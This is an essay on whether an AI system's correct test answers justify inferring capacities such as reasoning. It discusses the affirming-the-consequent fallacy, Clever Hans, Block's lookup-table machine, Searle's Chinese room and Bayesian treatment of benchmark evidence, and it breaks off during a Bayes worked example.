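# Inferring cognitive capacities from AI systems' correct answers: the affirming-the-consequent objection

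## Correct answers, capacities and the form of the argument

When an AI system answers test questions correctly, people often conclude that it has the capacity the test was designed to measure, such as reasoning, common sense or a grasp of what other people believe. Critics, including cognitive scientists, reply that this doesn't follow, because a system can arrive at a right answer in more than one way. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, which means inferring the "if" part of an "if … then" sentence from the "then" part.

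Most of the current dispute concerns language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and compute how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. Developers train a model on a corpus, a very large body of text. The model predicts the next piece, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so researchers call the training self-supervised. People wrote most of the text, and it reflects their beliefs and inferences, as *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) notes. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring.

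Suppose, then, that a benchmark consists of 100 arithmetic word problems. In one of them Maya has 12 apples, gives 5 to her brother and buys 3 bags with 4 apples in each, and the question is how many she has now. A language model answers 19, which is right, and it gets the other 99 right as well. Someone who sees the score concludes that the model can reason. Written out, the argument runs:

1. If the model can reason, it will answer the word problems correctly.
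2. The model answers the word problems correctly.
3. Therefore, the model can reason.

Published arguments are seldom this bare. *Language and Thought* (2025) defends the view that large language models such as GPT-4 are the only AI systems with substantial success at domain-general reasoning (reasoning not tied to one subject). Its evidence is largely performance that researchers have tested at length. But the paper adds that this performance goes beyond memorisation or anything close to it, and recalls that Descartes and Turing both treated intelligent conversation as a mark of reason. The remark about memorisation is meant to rule out another explanation of the scores, and nothing in lines 1 to 3 serves that purpose.

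### Validity, soundness and four argument forms

Line 1 is a conditional, a sentence of the form "if P, then Q", where P is the antecedent and Q is the consequent. Someone who asserts a conditional asserts neither P nor Q. At a minimum, the conditional rules out P being true while Q is false, so line 1 rules out a model that can reason but still gets the problems wrong.

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are gold, everything gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too. Another of its examples is that every pope lives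 at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Every line was true when he was pope, but the argument was still invalid, because the same form leads from round basketballs and a round Earth to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball. Since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, showing that lines 1 to 3 are invalid does nothing to show that the model can't reason.

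Four forms of argument start from a conditional and add one more premise. The conditional "if the power is out, the kitchen light won't come on" can illustrate all four.

| Form | Pattern | Everyday example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If P then Q; P; therefore Q | The power is out, so the light won't come on. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If P then Q; not Q; therefore not P | The light comes on, so the power isn't out. | Yes |
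| Affirming the consequent | If P then Q; Q; therefore P | The light won't come on, so the power is out. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | If P then Q; not P; therefore not Q | The power isn't out, so the light will come on. | No |

A blown bulb is a counterexample to both invalid forms, because the light is off even though the power is on, and the conditional is still true.

The argument about the word problems affirms the consequent, but its opponents can also make a logical error. Someone who accepts line 1, believes the model can't reason, and therefore predicts that it will fail the benchmark has denied the antecedent. Someone who sees the model fail and concludes that it can't reason is using modus tollens, which is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether line 1 is true and a model that can reason would get these problems right.

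Language models can produce the fallacy too. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict the next word. Given the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," such a model adds "Ann had lunch". According to the paper, the same internal circuits produce the model's valid conclusions from other premises. The paper argues that the valid completions aren't evidence of reasoning and the invalid one isn't a reasoning error, because the training aimed at plausible text rather than valid conclusions. This argument doesn't automatically apply to models that developers have further trained to give correct answers.

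Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, which are meant to guarantee their conclusion, from inductive arguments, which are meant only to give some grounds for it. A person who points to the 100 right answers may mean only that they are some evidence of reasoning. In that case the argument is inductive and should be judged by how strong the evidence is, not by whether the argument is valid.

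### Success, capacity and working as humans do

Arguments from test scores often run together three claims that a careful person might accept or reject separately:

- **The system succeeds at this task.** The model got these 100 problems right. This is behavioural success, meaning correct or human-like output, whatever produced it.
- **The system has the capacity.** The model can reason, which is a claim about more than its answers on this one test.
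- **The system works as humans do.** The model gets from the question to the answer by the kind of process that a person would go through.

A pupil who has copied the answer key passes the test without having the capacity it is meant to measure. A pocket calculator can multiply, in any ordinary sense of the word, but nobody thinks it does so the way a ten-year-old does with pencil and paper.

Experiments have also found correct answers without sound reasoning. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) examined models' written steps as well as their final answers on problems in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"). The models often reached the right answer through flawed steps, and now and then reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer. The best of them, LLaMA-2-70B, produced sound reasoning in about 31.7%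 of cases. These models are old, so the figures are no guide to current systems. Their final answers were also close to chance, so a right answer was already weak evidence of reasoning ability. Humans can also give correct answers without sound reasoning. In an earlier study by Van der Henst and colleagues, all the participants solved the problems, though not always for the correct reasons.

It is harder to tell from a system's answers whether it works as humans do. The comparison of syllogistic reasoning tested Google's PaLM 2 models on inferences from pairs of premises. Like people, the models were sensitive to the order of the terms even where order makes no logical difference. But the larger models did far better than people on some syllogisms. Neither the similarity nor the difference settles how the models get from the premises to their answers.

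Researchers can study whether a system succeeds at a task without claiming that it has a particular capacity. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a closely related one about an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Replacing the question does not involve inferring an answer to it, so someone who only wants to know whether machines can do well at the game commits no fallacy by testing them at it. The objection applies if they then treat the result as an answer to the original question.

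### Clever Hans

Psychologists had a similar dispute over a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, taught Hans for four years and by 1904 was showing him to visitors for free. Hans answered by tapping his foot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine, then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, identified calendar dates, and spelled words by tapping each letter's row and place on a chart.

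The people who believed in Hans had decent grounds for setting aside fraud and rote memory. Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a trick unlikely. Thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched him closely, and in September 1904 they reported that they had found no tricks and no unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Much of the public took this to mean that Hans could think, though the report didn't say so. Hans also solved new problems. Von Osten took this as proof that Hans had grasped what numbers mean, and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who led the later investigation, agreed that there were too many possible sums for von Osten to have drilled them one by one. But there could still be another rival explanation, that is, another way of producing the same success without the capacity.

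In *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes how the two of them and a colleague looked for it. Pfungst tested Hans both on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions whose answers nobody present knew. For sums of the second kind, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of question so that nobody could attribute the failures to tiredness.

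| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one run, von Osten himself held up the cards. Hans was right every time when von Osten had seen the number, but when he hadn't, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10.

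Hans was evidently getting something from the questioner, and the next step was to find out through which sense. With large blinders on, Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% when he could. An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly led to the wrong conclusion. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs.

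Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this. Pfungst later took the horse's role in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. All but two of them made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre.

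The cue also explained behaviour that had looked like thought. Pfungst showed that Hans tapped faster the further the questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number. Hans therefore tapped faster for large numbers, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence, as if he wanted to get through a dull job. When the questioner jerked his head a little late, Hans would stop his foot in mid-air and seem to catch his own mistake.

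Then Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind came out similarly. They matter because von Osten had an answer to the earlier results. Pfungst's argument was a modus tollens: if Hans could add, he would add correctly when nobody else knew the sum; he didn't; so he couldn't add. Von Osten rejected the conditional. He said Hans could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and played pranks. That explanation fits the difference between the two conditions about as well as Pfungst's does, but it doesn't explain why Hans tapped 14 for 3 plus 4 when the questioner knew the sum was 7.

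Stumpf had been willing to accept that Hans could think in concepts if a careful examination showed that nothing else would explain the facts. The same demand makes sense for the word problems. Someone has to name another way the model could have produced its 100 right answers, then set problems on which that way would give wrong ones. If the model still gets them right, the case for reasoning is stronger. Pfungst found that Hans couldn't calculate. This weakened the case for thought in animals, but he didn't think it justified returning to Descartes's view of animals as machines.

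Researchers now call this kind of unintended prompting the Clever Hans effect. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* (2012) mentions apparatus that others had built to keep experimenter and animal apart, but not everyone took this precaution. When Beran (2012) wrote *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, he had just reviewed a manuscript in which the experimenter set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the result. He complained that too many such papers were still getting through peer review.

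## Why the argument is invalid as stated, and what would make it valid

The three-line argument about the word problems is invalid, but hardly anyone writes it out like that. Critics who accuse researchers of affirming the consequent therefore have to show that the researchers' actual arguments take this form. The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin tried to show this for cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses computer models to explain how the brain produces thought and behaviour. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), they rewrote claims from the field's published papers as formal arguments.

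### From models to brains

The models are artificial neural networks, programs made up of many simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. (Language models are neural networks too, though many of Guest and Martin's examples concern vision.) Researchers train a network on a task such as naming the objects in photographs. They then check whether its outputs correlate with people's answers, or whether activity inside it correlates with recordings from people's brains. Guest and Martin find this argument behind many of the field's conclusions:

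1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

This is modus ponens, which is valid. Guest and Martin dispute line 1, and they doubt that anyone in the field would openly accept it. Cognitive scientists generally regard a good fit with the data as necessary for a model but not sufficient, and they also ask what the model explains. If correlation were enough, far too many things would count as brains. The paper cites a cautionary example in which neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Guest and Martin also think that line 1 reverses the dependence. If a model does what people do, its data should resemble theirs, so researchers can defend the conditional "if a model does what humans do, then it correlates with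 human behaviour or brain data". With this conditional in place of line 1, the argument affirms the consequent.

The way researchers treat failures gives Guest and Martin another reason to doubt that researchers believe line 1. A network that classifies ordinary photographs much as people do may call a panda a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in a way people wouldn't notice. A model that makes this mistake isn't doing what humans do. By modus tollens, anyone who held line 1 would have to conclude that the model doesn't correlate with human data. Researchers instead say that the network needs different training or a different design, or that the mistake may be human-like after all. Guest and Martin ask why researchers avoid modus tollens here but use the same conditional for modus ponens.

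Part of this has a decent answer. The researchers have already measured the correlation, so they can't conclude that it is absent. Someone who knows that the "if" part of a conditional is true and the "then" part is false should give up the conditional. The panda is a counterexample to line 1. The researchers may never have believed line 1, so they are less inconsistent than they look, but without it they can't validly infer from the correlation that the model does what humans do.

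Guest and Martin use two clocks to explain why line 1 is false. The clocks look identical and both show the right time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. A person can learn the time from either clock, but can't learn how one works by opening the other. Different mechanisms can produce the same input-output behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin's *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* adds everyday cases, such as a calculator and a person who both do sums, or a train and a horse that both carry a traveller between two places.

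Engineers have used the principle on a large scale. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij describe in *Modern Alchemy* how the Soviet Union and its allies cloned IBM's System/360 computers. The clones ran software written for the IBM machines, but their internal parts could be quite different. According to a 1980 CIA report, the instruction logic of one clone, the ES-1040, didn't seem to come from any Western machine. Anyone who inferred that it had IBM's circuits because it ran IBM's programs would have been wrong.

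Recasting the argument as an analogy doesn't help. By analogy, one could argue that because clockwork clocks show the time and need winding, digital clocks, which also show the time, need winding too. That conclusion is false, and Guest and Martin think the step from networks to brains has the same weakness. They borrow the philosopher John Norton's point that facts about the subject, rather than the form of the argument, determine when people may generalise. One sample of a chemical element gives the melting point of every sample because elements are uniform, but one lump of wax doesn't give the melting point of all wax because different waxes contain different substances. To generalise from networks to brains, somebody would need to know how the brain does the task, and nobody knows that yet.

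Guest and Martin's charge is narrower than some of its later uses. They object to inferences from neural networks to human brains and minds, but they don't deny that networks are useful models or that one might turn out to work just like human cognition. They say in a footnote that they don't advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems. They don't consider it fallacious merely to report that a network's layers correspond closely to activity in the visual system. Their formal charge also doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a correlation gives some degree of support to a conclusion.

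### From an AI system's answers to its own capacities

A mechanical clock and a digital clock can both tell the time. Someone who watches the digital clock for a week would be right to conclude that it keeps time, but wrong to conclude that it has cogs. Multiple realisability therefore counts against inferring from matching outputs that a language model works as humans do, a mistake known as the ascription fallacy. It doesn't show that it is wrong to infer that the model can reason.

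Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies the charge to this other inference, writing that to infer the method from the success is to affirm the consequent. In his view, a benchmark can show whether a system produces correct answers, but the question about intelligence is whether it uses general intelligence to produce them, by which he means the ability to deal with the full range of problems that people deal with. We can't tell from missing cookies who took them, or from a pass mark whether the candidate knew the subject or the answer key.

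One of Roitblat's examples is WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark based on an earlier set of pronoun puzzles. In one such puzzle, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. In a second version, the reason is that "they" advocated violence. A reader with common sense knows that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. But a program might get both right because "feared" tends to appear with councilmen in its training text and "advocated" with demonstrators. Roitblat counts ten models that scored above 85% on WinoGrande, and points out that we can't tell from the score which method each model used.

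Roitblat treats general intelligence as one of several causes that could produce the same score. If intelligence is defined this way, he is right that the score alone can't show which cause produced it. Some people would say that a system is intelligent if it can do enough of what intelligent people do, by whatever method. They aren't inferring a hidden cause from its effect, so the cookie jar example doesn't count against their view. Roitblat rejects that view, but the disagreement is about what intelligence is, which logic can't settle.

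### Whether anyone has committed a fallacy

People usually state one premise and a conclusion, as in "it got all hundred problems right, so it can reason", and leave the listener to supply the conditional that connects them. The wording fits two conditionals equally well. The argument is invalid if the missing premise is "if the model can reason, it will answer correctly", but valid if it is "if the model answers correctly, it can reason". That second conditional may be false.

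The usual rule in reconstructing an argument is to supply whatever premises make it valid, provided the speaker would accept them. A critic who instead supplies a conditional that makes the argument invalid is partly responsible for the fallacy. Guest and Martin's case therefore depends heavily on their claim about what researchers believe. If neuroscientists sincerely believed that correlation with human data is enough for doing what humans do, they would be arguing validly from a false premise. Guest and Martin recognise that people who commit the fallacy probably think they are using modus ponens.

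This defence achieves little, however, because any argument becomes valid with the added premise "if the premises so far are true, then so is the conclusion". Von Osten could have argued that any horse that taps the right totals can add, that Hans taps the right totals, and that Hans can therefore add. This argument is valid, but Hans couldn't add. A more useful question is whether any believable premise would make the argument valid. There are three main candidates.

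### Three repairs and what they cost

A necessity premise is the claim that only a system with the capacity could succeed at the task. For the word problems, the premise would be "only a system that can reason could answer these 100 problems correctly". Together with the score, this entails that the model can reason. Test designers often rely on such a premise. According to Roitblat, the people who devised the pronoun puzzles believed that statistical language models couldn't solve them without common sense.

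But the premise covers every system that could take the test, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, so a single counterexample refutes it. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that a program would need general intelligence to win at chess. The most successful chess programs instead searched a tree of possible moves and replies, and they couldn't do much else. How much the premise claims also depends on whether "could" covers every system that can be described without contradiction or only those that the laws of physics allow.

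Another repair is to define the capacity as a disposition to succeed, so that being able to reason just is being disposed to answer reasoning problems correctly. There is then no hidden cause to infer. The philosopher Ned Block developed the best version of this idea that he could in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in order to refute it. He started from Turing's test and defined intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition covers every sequence so that whether a system counts as intelligent doesn't depend on how clever or gullible a particular judge is.

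Philosophers had long objected to definitions of this kind, but Block showed that the usual objections don't do much damage here. One of them is that people can fake. Someone can act as if they were in pain when they aren't, so behaving that way isn't enough for pain. But it is hard to see how a system with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly in every possible conversation. Another is that a paralysed person may be intelligent without being disposed to answer anything. Block met this by changing the definition from a disposition to an ability, which someone can have without being in a position to use it. (He calls this ability a "capacity", in a purely behavioural sense.)

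Defining a capacity as a disposition to answer correctly has two drawbacks. First, 100 right answers don't establish a disposition to answer every such problem correctly. The tester still has to generalise from the problems on the list to the ones that aren't on it, and the pass may even have been a fluke. More varied testing can reduce this worry. The second drawback, which is harder to address, is that the definition may not match what people mean by the capacity. It works well for multiplication, since nobody who says that a pocket calculator can multiply means more than that it reliably gives the right products. But many people who ask whether a model can reason want to know whether it works the answers out or has them stored. If both ways of answering count as reasoning, they can't learn this from the score.

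The remaining repair is to list every rival explanation and rule each one out. Either the model can reason, or it had the answers stored, or it relied on a shortcut (a feature that goes with the right answer on this test but isn't what the test was meant to measure), and so on. If every possibility except reasoning is false, then the model can reason. This argument is also valid, and careful experimenters proceed in roughly this way.

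But the conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and there is no general way to know that it is. The men who inspected Hans ruled out tricks and familiar signals, but the questioner's tiny head movements weren't on their list. Guest and Martin raise a similar worry about correlations between networks and brains. Inferring the best explanation of such a correlation works only if there are good explanations to choose from, and their field may not have any yet. Several explanations can also be true together. A model might have 60 of its 100 answers stored and work out the other 40, so it isn't enough for the experimenter to show that storage doesn't explain the whole score.

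### Block's machine

Block's counterexample works against both the necessity premise and the dispositional definition. In a conversation test that lasts an hour, the participants can type only so many sentences, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write out every conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

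When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches for the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth line. If the programmers did their job, the machine will give a sensible reply to anything the judge types during the hour. So it meets the behavioural definition, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies in advance.

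If Block is right about the machine, then success in conversation, even guaranteed success, doesn't logically require intelligence. But he allows that a system can be intelligent without processing information the way humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds turn out to run on quite different mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. On his view, internal processing matters because some kinds rule out intelligence, though many others may not.

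One might object that the intelligence of any computer program belongs to its programmers. Block replies that this depends on what they put into it. If they build in general ways of learning and solving problems, the machine's intelligence is its own, much as a child's is. But when the machine Block imagines makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

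Another complaint is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. He answers with the example of Jones, who does brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by going second against one and first against the other, and copying each one's moves to the other board. People who find this out stop taking his games as evidence that he is a genius, without changing the meaning of any word. This is a good reply because it shows that the ordinary concept already allows a performance to mislead, though it doesn't show that any other unfamiliar way of succeeding would be misleading too.

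*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than the processes behind it. If that is right, Block hasn't shown that intelligence can't be defined in terms of behaviour, because a better description of intelligent linguistic behaviour might exclude his machine. This would help the dispositional definition. It would be less help to someone with a list of correct answers, who would also have to show that the model's behaviour meets the stricter description.

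### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) had published a different counterexample the year before, in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and his example was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this kind would answer that he didn't, although this isn't stated in the story.

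Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. The rules tell him how to match some Chinese symbols with others by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing he lacks.

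Searle makes a bolder argument than Block, whose machine is unintelligent because its processing is so crude. Searle thinks that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding, because a person could always carry it out without understanding anything. He says outright that his point goes beyond the fact that different machines can have the same inputs and outputs. Block, however, holds that some systems whose symbols are shuffled by a little person inside would be intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their states match those among ours.

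The best-known answer is what Searle calls the systems reply. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that system understands it. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system is now in him, so Searle concludes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing does. Defenders of the reply needn't accept that last step. A man who memorised a chess program as rules about numbers could produce excellent chess moves without knowing that he was playing chess, and it would be odd to deny that something in the arrangement was choosing moves. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like that. Searle says that the systems reply begs the question, but he assumes in his own answer that a system inside a person can't understand what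 the person doesn't.

Others grant that a room full of symbols wouldn't understand Chinese, and propose connecting the program to the world by putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he returns move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands none of them. Another suggestion is a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle instead imagines a man opening and closing valves in an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse, and denies that the man, the pipes, or the two together understand anything. By this stage the argument depends heavily on the reader sharing his reaction.

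The reply most relevant to test scores is that nobody can look inside another person's mind, so if behaviour is good enough evidence that other people understand Chinese, it should be good enough evidence that a computer does. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how anyone knows who has it. But he agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute mental states to it as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He would stop doing so on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. He therefore accepts the inference from behaviour to mind by default, but thinks that knowing about the program defeats it. A reader who isn't persuaded by the Chinese room argument doesn't have that reason to reject the inference.

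The Chinese room is also specifically about understanding. If the Chinese symbols were arithmetic problems and the man's rules produced correct sums, many people would say that he had done arithmetic without knowing it. The premise that correct answers require the capacity could therefore be false for understanding but true for calculation.

### Whether physics rescues the necessity premise

Nobody will ever build Block's machine. Suppose that a language model works with 50,000 possible tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text, and that a conversation lasts for 100 of them, which is about 75 English words. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible strings is

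50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most 75-word strings are gibberish, and a table would leave many of them out, but an hour's conversation is far longer than 75 words. Block's estimate assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences (a figure he calls arbitrary) and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Block suggests ways to shrink the table. Instead of listing every conversation in full, the programmers could store a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge supplies half of the 100 tokens, the tree still needs about 10²³⁵ branches. The programmers could also hold the test in Basic English, which has 850 words. For a 100-word conversation, half of it the judge's, the tree would then need about 10¹⁴⁶ branches, which is still far too many to store.

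Block's main answer is that his machine doesn't need to be physically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that could exist without contradiction is enough to refute a claim of that sort. He adds, more playfully, that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the whole table could fit into a space the size of a head. This is a fair reply to a definition of intelligence. But someone inferring a capacity from a real model's score needs only the weaker premise that no physically possible system without the capacity could succeed at the task. A machine that needs more atoms than the universe contains is not a counterexample to that premise.

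For a fixed benchmark, the weaker premise is plainly false, because a program could simply store the answers to 100 word problems, which fit on a sheet of paper. Varying the numbers doesn't help much. If Maya's problem uses whole numbers from 1 to 100, and she can't give away more apples than she has, there are about 50 million versions of it, and a table of the answers would fit on a phone. Even the table is unnecessary, because a single formula (apples at the start, minus those given away, plus bags times apples per bag) always gives the right answer. A program consisting only of this formula would get every version right, but it would give the wrong answer if the problem added that Maya ate one of the apples.

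The premise looks more plausible for an open-ended test, where the judge can ask about anything and chooses the questions only after the system is complete. A system that keeps giving good answers to such questions can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must have some more compact way of producing replies that nobody wrote down for it. The same calculation is a useful check on critics' proposals, such as Roitblat's suggestion for solving ARC-AGI without any reasoning by the model. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Developers would generate all the patterns that fit the test's assumptions, have people label each with its rule, and let the model report the labels. But a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, so his suggestion works only if the assumptions cut this down to a number that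 people could label.

However, a system can lack the capacity without being a lookup table, as the compact formula for Maya's apples shows. Block proposes a hybrid that would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those Joseph Weizenbaum used in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning people's statements into questions. He points out that such a machine needn't be perfect, since people in a long test would also get bored, misread things and ramble. Whether tricks could get a machine through a demanding conversation is an empirical question, and the size of the table doesn't answer it.

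Block considers an objection, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that would build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. Intelligence would then be the ability to respond sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching needed. Block replies that this definition already sets a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has conceded that internal processing matters. He also thinks the condition may not be enough. A computer could in principle reproduce someone's conversation by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. The searching wouldn't explode, but Block thinks the machine would be calculating particle paths and not thinking. He admits that he doesn't have the space to argue for this properly, and many people would disagree with him about such a complete simulation.

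The concession about internal processing is a serious problem for someone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to infer a capacity from success. Block says that if the laws of nature tied sensible responses to intelligence, some underlying mechanism would have to explain the tie, and intelligence would be that mechanism rather than the responses. Someone with a set of test results can accept this, because they only need success never to occur without the capacity, and the two don't have to be the same thing. But they still need a reason to think that every feasible way of passing an open-ended test involves the right mechanism, and neither the score nor the calculation provides one.

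If Searle is right, there can be no such reason in the case of understanding. The man in his Chinese room follows rules as compact as any real program's, so the number of atoms in the universe doesn't rule him out. He would be hopelessly slow, but a computer following the same rules wouldn't be, and Searle says that it understands no more than the man does. Defending a physical necessity premise for understanding therefore requires an answer to the Chinese room, as well as an estimate showing that a complete store of ready-made replies would need more atoms than the universe contains. For reasoning and calculation, nobody has either refuted or established the premise where the test is truly open-ended. The size estimate is more useful for eliminating rival explanations, because it rules out a complete store of replies.

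## How much a success supports the claim

Most people who cite a model's score as evidence of a capacity would readily concede that their argument isn't deductively valid. They would say that scientists routinely reason this way, trusting a hypothesis more when a result it predicts is observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* observes that we can't forecast the weather or explain why a car broke down by deduction alone. We can by induction, because its conclusions go beyond its premises, but for the same reason even a good induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. On this reply, the charge of affirming the consequent is correct but does little to weaken the inference, and the two sides should be arguing about how good the evidence is.

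### Abduction and Polya's pattern

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning of roughly this kind "abduction". In his schema, as reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Guest and Martin note that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They are right, but Peirce didn't claim much for abduction. He thought it supplies hypotheses worth testing, and that we then use deduction to work out what they predict and induction to judge whether they hold.

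By this standard, the score on the word problems gives someone a reason to suspect that the model can reason. It also gives them a reason to suspect that the model had the answers stored, which would make the score a matter of course too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised the general objection in 1958 that if infinitely many hypotheses could account for a fact, accounting for it can't be enough to single one out. A possible reply is that few of those hypotheses would explain the fact satisfactorily, and philosophers now mostly use "abduction" to mean inferring the best available explanation. That doesn't settle the case of the word problems, because reasoning and stored answers would both explain the score well.

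In 1954, the mathematician George Polya proposed a similar pattern, in which A implies B, B is true, and so A is more credible. He thought no reasonable person doubted it. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau found an exception in *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Suppose the trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and they are running every 15 minutes today. If they run that often every day, today's schedule is no reason to think that today is Monday.

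When A implies B, the probability of A given B is the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Observing B therefore makes A more probable, except when B was already certain, as it was with the trains. The less people expected B, the larger the increase. If A starts at 20% and people were 90% sure of B, observing B raises A only to 22%. If they gave B a 25% chance, observing it raises A to 80%.

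### Bayes' rule and the word problems

Polya's pattern assumes that a system with the capacity is certain to pass. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, doesn't need that assumption. Let C stand for "the model has the capacity" and E for "the model passes the test", and let P(C | E) be the probability of C given E. In its odds form, the rule is

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

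The left side gives the odds, after the test, that the model has the capacity. The first fraction on the right gives the prior odds, which are the odds before the test. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the success if the model has the capacity divided by its probability if the model lacks it.

Suppose someone starts with a 0.2 probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a model can reason, and thinks a model that can reason has a 0.9 probability of passing a set of word problems. If a model that can't reason has a 0.6 probability of passing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a pass raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability to about 0.27. If a model that can't reason has only a 0.05 probability of passing, the likelihood ratio is 18, so a pass raises the odds to 4.5 and the probability to about 0.82.

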